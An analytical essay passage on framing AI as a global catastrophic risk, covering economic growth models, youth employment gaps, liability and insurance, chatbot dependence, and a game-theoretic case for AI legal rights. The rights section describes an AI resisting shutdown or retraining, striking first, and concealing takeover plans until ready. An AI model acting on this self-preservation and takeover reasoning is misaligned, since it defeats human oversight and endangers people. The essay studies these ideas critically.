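Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, but raises it above 90% in one of Jones's cases if AI also halves the death rate, because future generations would live longer too. This result is awkward for longtermists, but the model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If people could wait twenty years and get the same medicine from a safer system, they would have little reason to take such a gamble. Jones accepts that delay may be best while safety research is still reducing the risk. The post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* extends the model to include pauses. After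 a correction to its code in August 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same danger in both cases. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to more cautious limits. Anyone who shares Parfit's view of extinction would want lower limits.

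### What would safety be worth?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) later asked how much a country should spend to reduce the risk if AI is coming anyway. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Jones applies the same reasoning to AI. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per American.

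The amount worth spending also depends on what the money achieves. In the main case, the risk of extinction is 1% over about ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of that removable part. On these assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8% of its output on safety every year for a decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of output a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. Neither the main case nor the simulations place any value on future generations.

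Jones's figure, one per cent of American output, is now about $340 billion a year. That is far more than the package Shulman and Thornley proposed, which would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The weak point is again that nobody has measured how much an extra billion dollars of safety research reduces the risk, and the field probably could not use $340 billion well next year. In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because the danger was small or spending did little to reduce it. The 65% is also not the probability that such spending is justified, since Jones chose the range for each assumption. The estimate does show that a selfish taxpayer could reasonably want to spend a great deal if good projects existed.

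### When output rises and most people lose

In all these calculations, the economy is the benefit to be gained, and everyone receives an equal share of it. But economic change may also be the harm. In an example with invented numbers, a country has 100 households, of which 90 live on wages and 10 own all the businesses. AI raises output by half but takes over much of the paid work.

| | Total output | Wages of 90 households | Profits of 10 households |
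|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| After AI | 150 | 30 | 120 |

If nine in ten households lost half their income while their country's total output rose, the damage would not reach Bostrom and Cirkovic's $10 trillion threshold, however large the country was, because there would be no net loss of output. The American state laws would not apply either, because lost wages aren't property damage and the losses wouldn't come from a single incident.

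Lost output used to be a fair guide to mass unemployment, because idle workers produced nothing. In the Great Depression, about a quarter of American workers had no job, and the country's output fell by more than a quarter. AI could do the work of the people it displaced, so mass unemployment might no longer reduce output.

Economists can measure this kind of harm. If we apply logarithmic utility to each household in the example, the change is as bad as cutting everyone's income by about 40%. The diminishing returns that made Jones's society reluctant to gamble also mean that a poor family loses more welfare when it loses a dollar than a rich family gains when it receives one. A threshold based on household incomes could therefore detect a catastrophe that one based on output would not. However, it would require far more data, and lawmakers would have to agree on how much weight to give each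 group.

The loss in the example is also easy to reverse in principle. A 25% tax on profits would raise 30, enough to restore the old wages, and the owners would still have more than twice what they began with. Whether the change is a catastrophe depends largely on whether the government could and would collect that tax. If the owners could block it indefinitely because the state relied on technology they controlled, the income problem would have become one of power, which is close to gradual disempowerment. Concentrated ownership is therefore a greater long-run danger than unemployment alone.

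Other thresholds are so low that they would count a mild slowdown as a catastrophe. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that if the data centre boom ended and investors lost their gains on AI shares, American growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year, without anything resembling a recession. Half a per cent of American output is about $170 billion, which is more than the $100 billion loss that was enough for a catastrophe in the Delphi survey.

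### What the evidence shows so far

Nothing like mass unemployment has happened, but young people in some jobs are finding it harder to get started. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined American payroll records up to June 2026 and found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the economy. But in the jobs whose tasks AI can most easily do, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in other jobs. The gap had been 15% a year earlier, and older workers had no comparable gap.

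Employers seem to have cut back on hiring more than they have dismissed people. Employment fell mostly in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it to assist workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at the textbook knowledge that beginners rely on than at knowledge gained through long practice. This would explain why age matters so much, but it would also create a problem later, because experienced workers start out as beginners.

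It is still uncertain how much of the gap AI has caused. The gap shrinks when the researchers take education into account, and some of the trends began before AI was widely used. The payroll sample also shows larger gaps than national surveys do. But the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology companies and computing jobs, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so neither conditions in the technology sector nor interest rates are enough to explain it.

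France shows a similar pattern under very different employment law. Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in jobs open to automation. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*, permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen 28.3% since November 2022 in the most exposed jobs, against 7.5% in the least exposed. For young software developers, it had fallen 42%. Permanent contracts also ended less often, and companies that used AI intensively did not employ significantly fewer people in total than other companies.

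The French researchers don't claim that AI caused the change either. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* explains that they didn't measure how intensively companies used AI until early 2026, well after hiring had begun to diverge. Seeing the same pattern in two countries makes a coincidence less likely, but both had rising interest rates and a slump in technology hiring at about the same time.

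If AI does replace this work, low-paid office staff will bear much of the loss. Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* describes a second French study, in which women held 63% of the most exposed jobs but about half of all jobs. In business administration, AI could do more of the work of clerical staff, who earned an average of €13.10 an hour after deductions, than of managers, who earned €29.70. But exposure only measures what AI could do, and a company whose costs fell might win new customers and hire more clerks.

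The growth in Jones's model hasn't arrived. American spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, but Furman estimates that it has raised output by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Adding the effect of higher share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. These figures measure the effect of extra spending and exclude any gain in productivity. Furman sees a few signs of such a gain but calls them debatable and not large. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also finds small effects on productivity.

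The gains in wealth have been much larger and less evenly spread. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* reports that higher-income Americans who own AI shares have become much wealthier and increased their spending. This looks a little like the invented country, since owners are gaining before most workers have gained anything. But overall employment has held up, and shareholders' gains depend on expected profits that may never come.

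### Taxes, liability and insurance

Economics also offers ways to reduce catastrophic risk. If an AI company releases a dangerous model, it keeps the profit, while people all over the world share the danger. Economists call this an externality, and the usual remedy is to make the company pay for it. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips that train and run AI and spend the money on safety research. The tax would be fairly easy to collect and would fund a public good, but it would apply equally to a chip that forecasts the weather and one that trains a dangerous model.

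Liability can be more precise, because courts make a company pay for the harm it actually causes. A company that expects to pay has a reason to find the cheapest precautions, which it probably knows better than any regulator. This works less well as the harm grows. If a company worth $500 billion sells a product with a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion. But the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected bill is at most $5 billion, and its owners have a financial reason to prevent only a twentieth of the harm. After human extinction, the company would pay nothing, because no courts or people would remain.

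Compulsory insurance could fill part of the gap. An insurer would charge careful companies less and have its own reasons to inspect them. But to set a price, it needs to know how often disasters happen and what they cost, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to put figures on disasters that nobody has seen. They start from a precedent in American terrorism insurance. The government sends insurers a detailed story about an attack that never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and asks what they would have to pay. The insurers can answer because they know which buildings and workers they cover. For AI, the process would have three steps:

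1. One group writes detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes.
2. Underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers, estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do.
3. Decision-makers combine the results and use them to inform their judgement.

The groups would then repeat the work, using what they had learned to improve the scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Each round should move some catastrophes from the third category to the second. An analyst who relies only on history will treat the risk from the second and third categories as if it were zero.

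They adapt a standard formula from insurance, in which the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the damage from one of them. If a certain kind of disaster happened once every 200 years on average and cost $2 trillion each time, the expected loss would be $10 billion a year. This is the usual calculation of probability times harm, but the full formula can also be used to estimate how bad an unlucky decade could be, which matters to anyone who has to keep enough money in reserve.

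Carpenter and colleagues want the scenario writers and the underwriters to work independently, because a writer who also set the probabilities might be tempted to give a frightening story a high probability. Detail also helps, because an underwriter can assess the likelihood of each step in a ten-step story more easily than that of a vague fear like "AI causing a pandemic." The exercise could therefore lower some estimates as well as raise others.

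Carpenter and colleagues' method would not produce figures as reliable as those for car accidents. Terrorism insurers know what a bomb does to a building, but nobody knows as much about how an AI system might escape control. The scenarios could also overlap, so adding up their losses would count some disasters twice, as with the 24 risks in the Delphi survey. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deep uncertainty would remain, and say that selling insurance is not the aim in itself. The best reason to try their method is that governments and companies already make decisions that imply some price for these risks, usually without writing it down.

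None of these tools would do much for the 90 households in the example. Their employers did nothing unlawful, no accident occurred, and there is no date on which to file a claim. Governments usually deal with such losses through taxes, unemployment benefits, training, or wider ownership of shares. People who think of the economic future only as a source of catastrophic risk may overlook those remedies, because none of them makes an AI system safer.

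### Does economic disruption belong on the list?

One argument for treating economic disruption as a catastrophic risk is that its worst forms would be catastrophic by any reasonable standard. Bostrom and Cirkovic included economic collapse among their candidates, and the experts in the Delphi survey gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 even with reasonable precautions. People who could never regain their income or political influence would have suffered a lasting loss, even if no one died. If official lists omit such losses, the agencies that prepare for disasters will have no reason to study them.

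Another argument is that growth and danger may arrive together. Jones points out that an AI capable of transforming living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity. Separate studies of jobs and of extinction could each miss one of the two. In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2022) observed that economists had mostly studied AI's effects on labour markets and had neglected existential risk. Naudé called that risk "still science fiction", partly because AI systems were still narrow at the time, but wanted economists to work on it so as not to leave it to longtermists.

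The opposing case is for treating economic change separately from catastrophic risk. Economists can follow jobs and wages month by month and correct their forecasts, which they can't do for extinction. Most economic harm is also reversible, and people disagree about whether some of the changes are harmful at all. A shorter working week and mass unemployment both reduce hours of work, but they differ in who still gets paid. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), a set of lecture slides by Jones, lists long-run growth, the split of income between workers and owners, and catastrophic risk as separate topics. This separation lets an economist study wages without first deciding whether AI might kill everyone. It also suits people who see AI as a normal technology.

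Calling disruption catastrophic could delay help. Governments that waited for a disaster would ignore a 19% gap in the employment of young workers, although a modest training or hiring scheme might do the most good at that stage. If every serious economic problem counted as a catastrophe, the word would no longer help anyone decide what to prevent first.

The case for separate terms is stronger for most of what economists can observe today. Falling recruitment, lower wages and a rising share of income for owners are serious in their own right, and they deserve attention without anyone having to predict the end of civilisation. The case for the catastrophic label becomes stronger when a change threatens people's ability to reverse it. An economist could watch for that by asking whether governments can still tax the owners of AI, and whether voters who lose income can still get a law changed.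 A country might pass both tests despite high unemployment, or fail them despite full employment if a few companies are all-powerful.

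## How does the framing handle relations between people and AI systems?

People who treat AI as a catastrophic risk say a lot about whether AI systems might fight humans for control, and much less about how the two might live together. Emotional dependence on chatbots does too little harm to any one person to meet the usual thresholds for catastrophe. Giving AI systems authority over human decisions counts as a route to catastrophe if people could never take that authority back, but hardly counts if they gave it up willingly and lived well. The framing doesn't cover what people owe to AI systems, although two scholars have used it to argue that AI systems should have legal rights.

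### Companionship and dependence

Many people already use chatbots for company. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures suggesting that Character.AI, which offers AI characters to talk to, handled 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume. The paper reports a randomised trial with 981 people, which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran to find out how chatbots affect their users.

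The participants agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned one of three types of conversation, which made nine groups. Some participants could talk about anything, some received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology. Questionnaires measured loneliness, how much people socialised, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life.

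By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes, but the comparisons between groups are more reliable. For the same time spent, people who spoke with the chatbot in either voice ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, by about a tenth of a point or less on scales of 1 to 4 and 1 to 5. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who had free conversations.

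More worryingly, people who spent longer with the chatbot each day finished the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show that the extra time caused the harm. Growing loneliness may have led some of them to talk for longer. Most participants also used the chatbot very little. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28. More than 70% had never used a companion chatbot before. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who spend hours every evening with an AI partner, and none about the effects over several years.

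If heavy use does cause harm, the total could be very large without reaching any of the thresholds for catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that chatbots made 1% of a billion users chronically lonely. Fang and colleagues cite research linking chronic loneliness to a nearly 30% higher risk of death. If loneliness caused all of that increase, and 8 in every 1,000 of these 10 million people would otherwise die each year, there would be about 24,000 extra deaths a year. That is hundreds of times the figure in the American state laws, but those laws require the deaths to come from a single incident. It would take more than 400 years for the deaths to reach Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of 10 million. They would also be hard to detect among the roughly 60 million deaths worldwide each year, and no doctor could say which patients had died because of a chatbot.

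Most of the harm wouldn't involve death. If each of the billion users spent ten minutes less a day with other people, humanity would lose about 7 million years of company annually. Some users would miss it badly and others wouldn't notice. The severity scale in the Delphi survey didn't cover such losses. European law comes closer, because it includes effects on public health and doesn't require a minimum number of victims.

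Dependence could still contribute to a catastrophe by making people easier to manipulate. In the trial, participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it. One researcher told Axios that as AI grows more powerful, people will find it harder to tell when it is manipulating them, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*. A government or company that controlled the trusted companion of hundreds of millions of people could influence an election or discourage resistance to a coup. People who study catastrophic risk would take that seriously, but they would be concerned about the coup, which they could prevent without reducing anyone's loneliness.

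### Who decides when AI gives better advice?

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly over whether people should ever hand decisions to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that asking people to give up all control over the future in return for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch". Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that nobody should accept a "handover" of society.

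Three days later, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees close to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believed that humans would and should hand over authority to AI safely instead of fighting to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the report and adds that rival companies privately feared such talk would strengthen political opposition to the industry, so the dispute was partly commercial. What staff tell reporters isn't company policy, and Anthropic responded that it trains its Claude models to preserve human control.

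Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes at length. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since ancient times that it produces faster and better decisions than democracy. Amodei doubted this, but said that even if it were true, people should not trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He also distinguished AI governing society from AI doing a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

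His earlier remarks were less clear. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* cites a February interview with The New York Times in which he said that, where lives or safety were at stake, people would "really want to turn it over" to AI. In late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would be leaders who gave orders to humans. These remarks don't prove that he favours rule by AI, since the second was a prediction rather than a recommendation, and even a self-driving car makes life-critical decisions. They do show how hard it is to separate tasks from government, because some tasks, such as deciding who receives a scarce organ or which suspect the police should watch, are ones that officials perform on the public's behalf.

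Keeping a human in charge may also mean less than it seems. An AI system might get 95 diagnoses in 100 right where a doctor gets 85. If the doctor overrules the system whenever they disagree, patients do no better than they would with the doctor alone. If the doctor always defers, patients do better, but the doctor's approval is a formality. The doctor can improve on the system only by recognizing its wrong answers, which gets harder as the system improves. A minister who relied on AI for economic policy would face the same problem, with the added difficulty of having to choose between goals as well as predict results.

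If such delegation spread until nobody could reverse it, it would become gradual disempowerment, which some researchers already count as a catastrophe. But Amodei's argument about legitimacy would apply even to an AI government that harmed no one and that people could dismiss at any time. Multiplying probability by harm can't account for that objection, because the harm would be zero.

Multiplying probability by harm also doesn't identify who is responsible. On 30 October 2026, according to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He thought many of the ethical principles for AI were already known, and that the world now needed institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. If a soldier and an automated weapon killed the wrong person equally often, the expected number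 of deaths would be the same, but it would be much less clear whom to put on trial for the deaths the weapon caused. The oversight the Pope wants would need people with enough time and knowledge to refuse, or they would be in the same position as the doctor who always defers.

### Why both sides might strike first

The framing is more useful for discussing conflict between people and AI systems. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory in *AI Rights for Human Safety* to argue that current law makes such conflict more likely. They focus on AI systems that plan strategically, have different goals from humans, and could win a fight against them but might also lose.

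The law treats an AI system as the property of the company that made it. If the system shares only 40% of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts will back the company. A system that can foresee this has a reason to resist or to act first. In the model, an "attack" by humans includes ordinary acts such as shutting the system down or retraining it, since either would stop it from pursuing its goals. An attack by the AI is any attempt to disempower or destroy humanity. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters.

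| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

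Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down and has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be deleted might help a little, but Salib and Goldstein think it would be fragile. Humans would be giving up some of their 5,000 so that the AI would rather obey than fight. If a surprise attack were worth only 3,999 to humans, no transfer would satisfy both sides. The AI would need at least 1,000 to make obedience as good as war, which would leave humans with 2,999, and they could get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone. Because humans would be giving something up, the AI would also have reason to expect them to withdraw the right later.

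The result depends on a surprise attack being worth more than peace. If an attack were worth only 2,000, neither side would want to break a peace, and there would be no dilemma for the law to solve. Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking are relevant to this assumption because an AI that gained little from disempowering humanity would have only a weak reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

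### Small trades instead of a peace treaty

Salib and Goldstein propose that humans and AI systems make ordinary contracts with each other. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. A contract in which they promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. For ordinary contracts to work, the AI would also need the right to own property, since otherwise anyone could take its earnings, and the right to sue people who deliberately damaged it. Corporations, which aren't human either, already have these rights.

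In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. But an attack can happen only once. If trade continues, each side has earned 5,001 after 1,667 trades, which is more than the attack would have brought.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

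Each side now does best by trading, as long as it expects the other to trade too. But if either side expects an attack, it still does better to attack first than to be caught unprepared. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights in law could help here too, because it would signal to AI systems that humans intended to trade.

The calculation leaves out discounting, the practice of giving later gains less weight than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would in general only increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would add up to only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and a surprise attack would again be the better choice. An impatient AI, or one that expected humans to replace it soon, might therefore attack.

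Some evidence from human societies suggests that trade discourages violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. According to a review that Salib and Goldstein cite, about twice as many studies link trade between countries with peace as find the opposite. But trade does not guarantee peace, since Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914. The human cases also involve parties of roughly similar abilities, who would still need each other's goods and labour the following year.

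### Would rights give AI too much power?

An AI that could earn and keep money could also use it to buy weapons, political influence or computing power to improve itself. It might trade peacefully with humans until the money it earned from them made it strong enough to win easily, and then attack.

Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make little difference to a system too weak to threaten anyone, or to one so strong that it could win without losses. For the systems in between, they think conflict is almost certain without rights, so at worst rights would delay it. They accept that the delay could make the eventual conflict worse, and propose attaching duties to the rights. AI systems might have to report how they used their computing power, for example, and get human approval before improving themselves. Fines would then work as a deterrent, because the systems would have something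 to lose. They don't propose broad rights to privacy, self-improvement or reproduction, since an AI can copy itself in moments and could soon outnumber people.

This reply depends on the assumption that conflict is the default. If most misaligned systems would never attack even without rights, granting rights would give them wealth without preventing a war. Rights would also be hard to take back once millions of people did business with AI systems. Salib and Goldstein expect people to unite against AI after a frightening attack, but a system planning a takeover would have good reason to avoid frightening anyone until it was ready.

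Pope Leo objected to AI rights on other grounds, saying that rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. A company might let an AI system sign a risky contract, leaving the victims to sue a system that has no money. Lawmakers could prevent much of this by keeping developers liable for what their systems do. But liability would also give developers a reason to keep tight control of those systems, which is what Salib and Goldstein want to change.

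### Would a far stronger AI need to trade?

Under the standard economic principle of comparative advantage, people could still have something to sell to an AI that is better than them at everything. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost earnings. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her even though Alice is faster. In the same way, an AI whose scarcest resource was computer chips might pay people to maintain its machines so that it could use its chips for work it valued more.

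The argument from comparative advantage fails if the AI is short of something people need to live, because it shows only that trade is better than no contact, not that trade is better than theft. An AI short of energy, for example, would have a reason to take over the world's power supply and leave people without it. Even when both sides could gain from trade, people's gain might be too small to live on. If an AI valued a person's work at a dollar a day and the person's food and land cost ten, the AI would do better to take the land.

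The common objection that people don't trade with ants is a poor guide to whether AI systems would trade with people. Ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops or checking foundations for rot. A million of them eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost a few dollars in sugar. People could not get this work out of them by force. The main obstacle to trade is that nobody can tell ants what to do or promise to pay them, whereas AI systems can talk to people.

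Trade between people and AI systems may not last, even if the two sides can talk. The stronger party can find a cheaper replacement, as farmers did when they switched from horses to tractors, or it can reshape the weaker party to suit itself. People may once have benefited from wolves that warned them of danger, but over thousands of years they bred the wolves into dogs, which they own. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could stay useful by learning new skills, and could discourage an attack by preparing to destroy the AI's supply of chips. Neither plan would help much against an AI that could make its own chips and robots in places people couldn't reach.

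### Governed mutualism

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, starts from cooperation instead of conflict. Chakraborty argues that obedience, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, is a poor model for AI systems that learn and that change the people who use them. The paper proposes "conditional mutualism under governance" instead. In biology, mutualism is a relationship between species that benefits both. Cleaner fish, for example, feed safely inside the mouths of predators whose teeth they clean. Under the proposal, people and AI systems would develop together under institutions that keep the benefits mutual and the arrangement reversible.

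Chakraborty models the coexistence of people and AI systems with equations that link physical, psychological and social conditions. In simulations, both sides do well and neither dominates when governance is moderate. Too little or too much governance can lead to domination, a relationship stuck at a low level of benefit, or AI systems that have no room to develop. These results follow from the equations' assumptions, not from observations of people and AI systems, so a government can't use them to decide how much regulation is enough. The proposal is more useful as a list of what to protect. The list includes psychological safety and people's ability to contest decisions, which would bring chatbot dependence and the dispute over authority into the same discussion as physical danger.

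### What each description leaves out

Describing the relationship only as a hazard leaves out its benefits. A chatbot that keeps a housebound person company may do a lot of good without making any catastrophe less likely. The description also leaves out losses that could occur even in an entirely safe society. In a June 2026 essay that Mint describes, Amodei argued that people need purpose and independence as well as money, and that an AI-driven future could be comfortable but give them little sense of achievement.

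AI systems might also have interests of their own. Salib and Goldstein avoid the question of whether AI can be conscious, because scientists and philosophers disagree about it and because people have a poor record of granting rights that require sacrifice out of kindness. They point out that factory farming is legal and common even though animals can suffer. Their argument supports protecting AI systems when doing so makes people safer, so it offers much less to a harmless system that could suffer than to a dangerous one that felt nothing. The Delphi experts had similar trouble fitting AI welfare into a scale designed for harm to people.

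Fear can also make the danger worse. In the model with trade, peace and war are both stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on what each side expects of the other. If people treated every AI system as an enemy to shut down, a system that understood this would have a stronger reason to resist.

Ignoring the hazard would be at least as serious a mistake. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend may forget that a company owns it, can change it overnight and may profit from longer conversations. In Fang and colleagues' trial, participants who saw the chatbot as a friend socialised less and depended on it more. A trading partner may keep its promises only while it needs the trade, so a government that gave AI systems property rights would still have to watch how powerful they were becoming.

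For chatbots, at least, researchers could measure the benefits and harms together by repeating the trial for a year or more with heavy users of companion chatbots and asking a randomly chosen group to stop. If those who stopped became less lonely and saw more of their friends, governments would have good grounds to act without calling the problem a catastrophe.

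## What does the framing leave out?

Critics of treating AI as a global catastrophic risk make two main objections. The first is that talk of catastrophe draws attention and money away from harm that AI already does. The largest experiments on this found no consistent effect on public opinion, but they can't show whether such talk affects budgets or lawmakers' time. The second objection is that a civilisation could avoid every catastrophe and still achieve only a small part of what was possible. This is hard to dispute in principle, but people disagree about whether anyone can do much about it.

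### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In June 2023, a month after the *Statement on AI Risk*, *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. The philosopher Huw Price quotes it at length in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The editors called such warnings "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. They also thought the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

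The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, known for exposing racial and gender bias in face-analysis software, objected more narrowly that year to ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an extract from her book *Unmasking AI* in MIT Technology Review, she argued that this ranking shifts resources and "legislative attention" away from existing harms. She added that companies that claim to fear for humanity could choose not to release the tools they say might end it. She did support action against some deadly uses of AI, including a ban on weapons that choose their own targets.

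Price replies to *Nature* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers put the risk of catastrophic failure at one in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about one in 100. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggests a much stricter limit of about one in 10 million, based on commercial aviation. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were among the least worried groups, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which is 38,000 times that limit. The comparison is loose, since a flight lasts hours and the forecast covers most of a century, but the gap is wide enough that dismissing the risk is hard to defend.

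One objection is that this principle would forbid almost anything for which somebody could describe a terrible enough result. Price accepts the objection in general but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

This answers the editors better than it answers Buolamwini, who was complaining about how resources are divided. On that question, Price says that good regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk, and that decisions made now may limit what people can do later. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also wanted people to discuss both. The claim that fear of extinction weakens regulation has become harder to defend. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety helped draft a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it.

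### Three experiments with 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

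In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

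The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a scale of 1 to 5. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause those harms by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

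In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale of 1 to 10. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for their many comparisons, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off for statistical significance. They checked again in the third and largest experiment and found no such drop, so the earlier one may have been due to chance. These experiments are good evidence against a large and immediate distraction effect, but they don't exclude a small one, or one that builds up over years of news coverage.

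They also can't show how institutions behave. A parliamentary committee that spends a day on extinction has one day less for other subjects, even if its members worry about those subjects as much as before. To test Buolamwini's charge directly, researchers would have to count hearings, laws and grants, and estimate what would have happened without the 2023 statement.

The concept of a global catastrophe has clearly influenced what a funder worked on in at least one case. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who led the funder Open Philanthropy, explained its decision to make AI a priority. He thought automation might greatly worsen inequality and job prospects, but expected to give this less attention than misuse and accidents. His reasons were that job losses would probably come gradually, were less likely to amount to a global catastrophe,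 and were somewhat less neglected. Research on present harms did not necessarily lose money as a result, since Open Philanthropy might otherwise have spent it on something unrelated to AI.

California's record suggests that lawmakers can deal with both catastrophic and scattered harms. Its law on catastrophic AI risk excludes scattered harms, but within weeks of signing it, the governor also signed a law that requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

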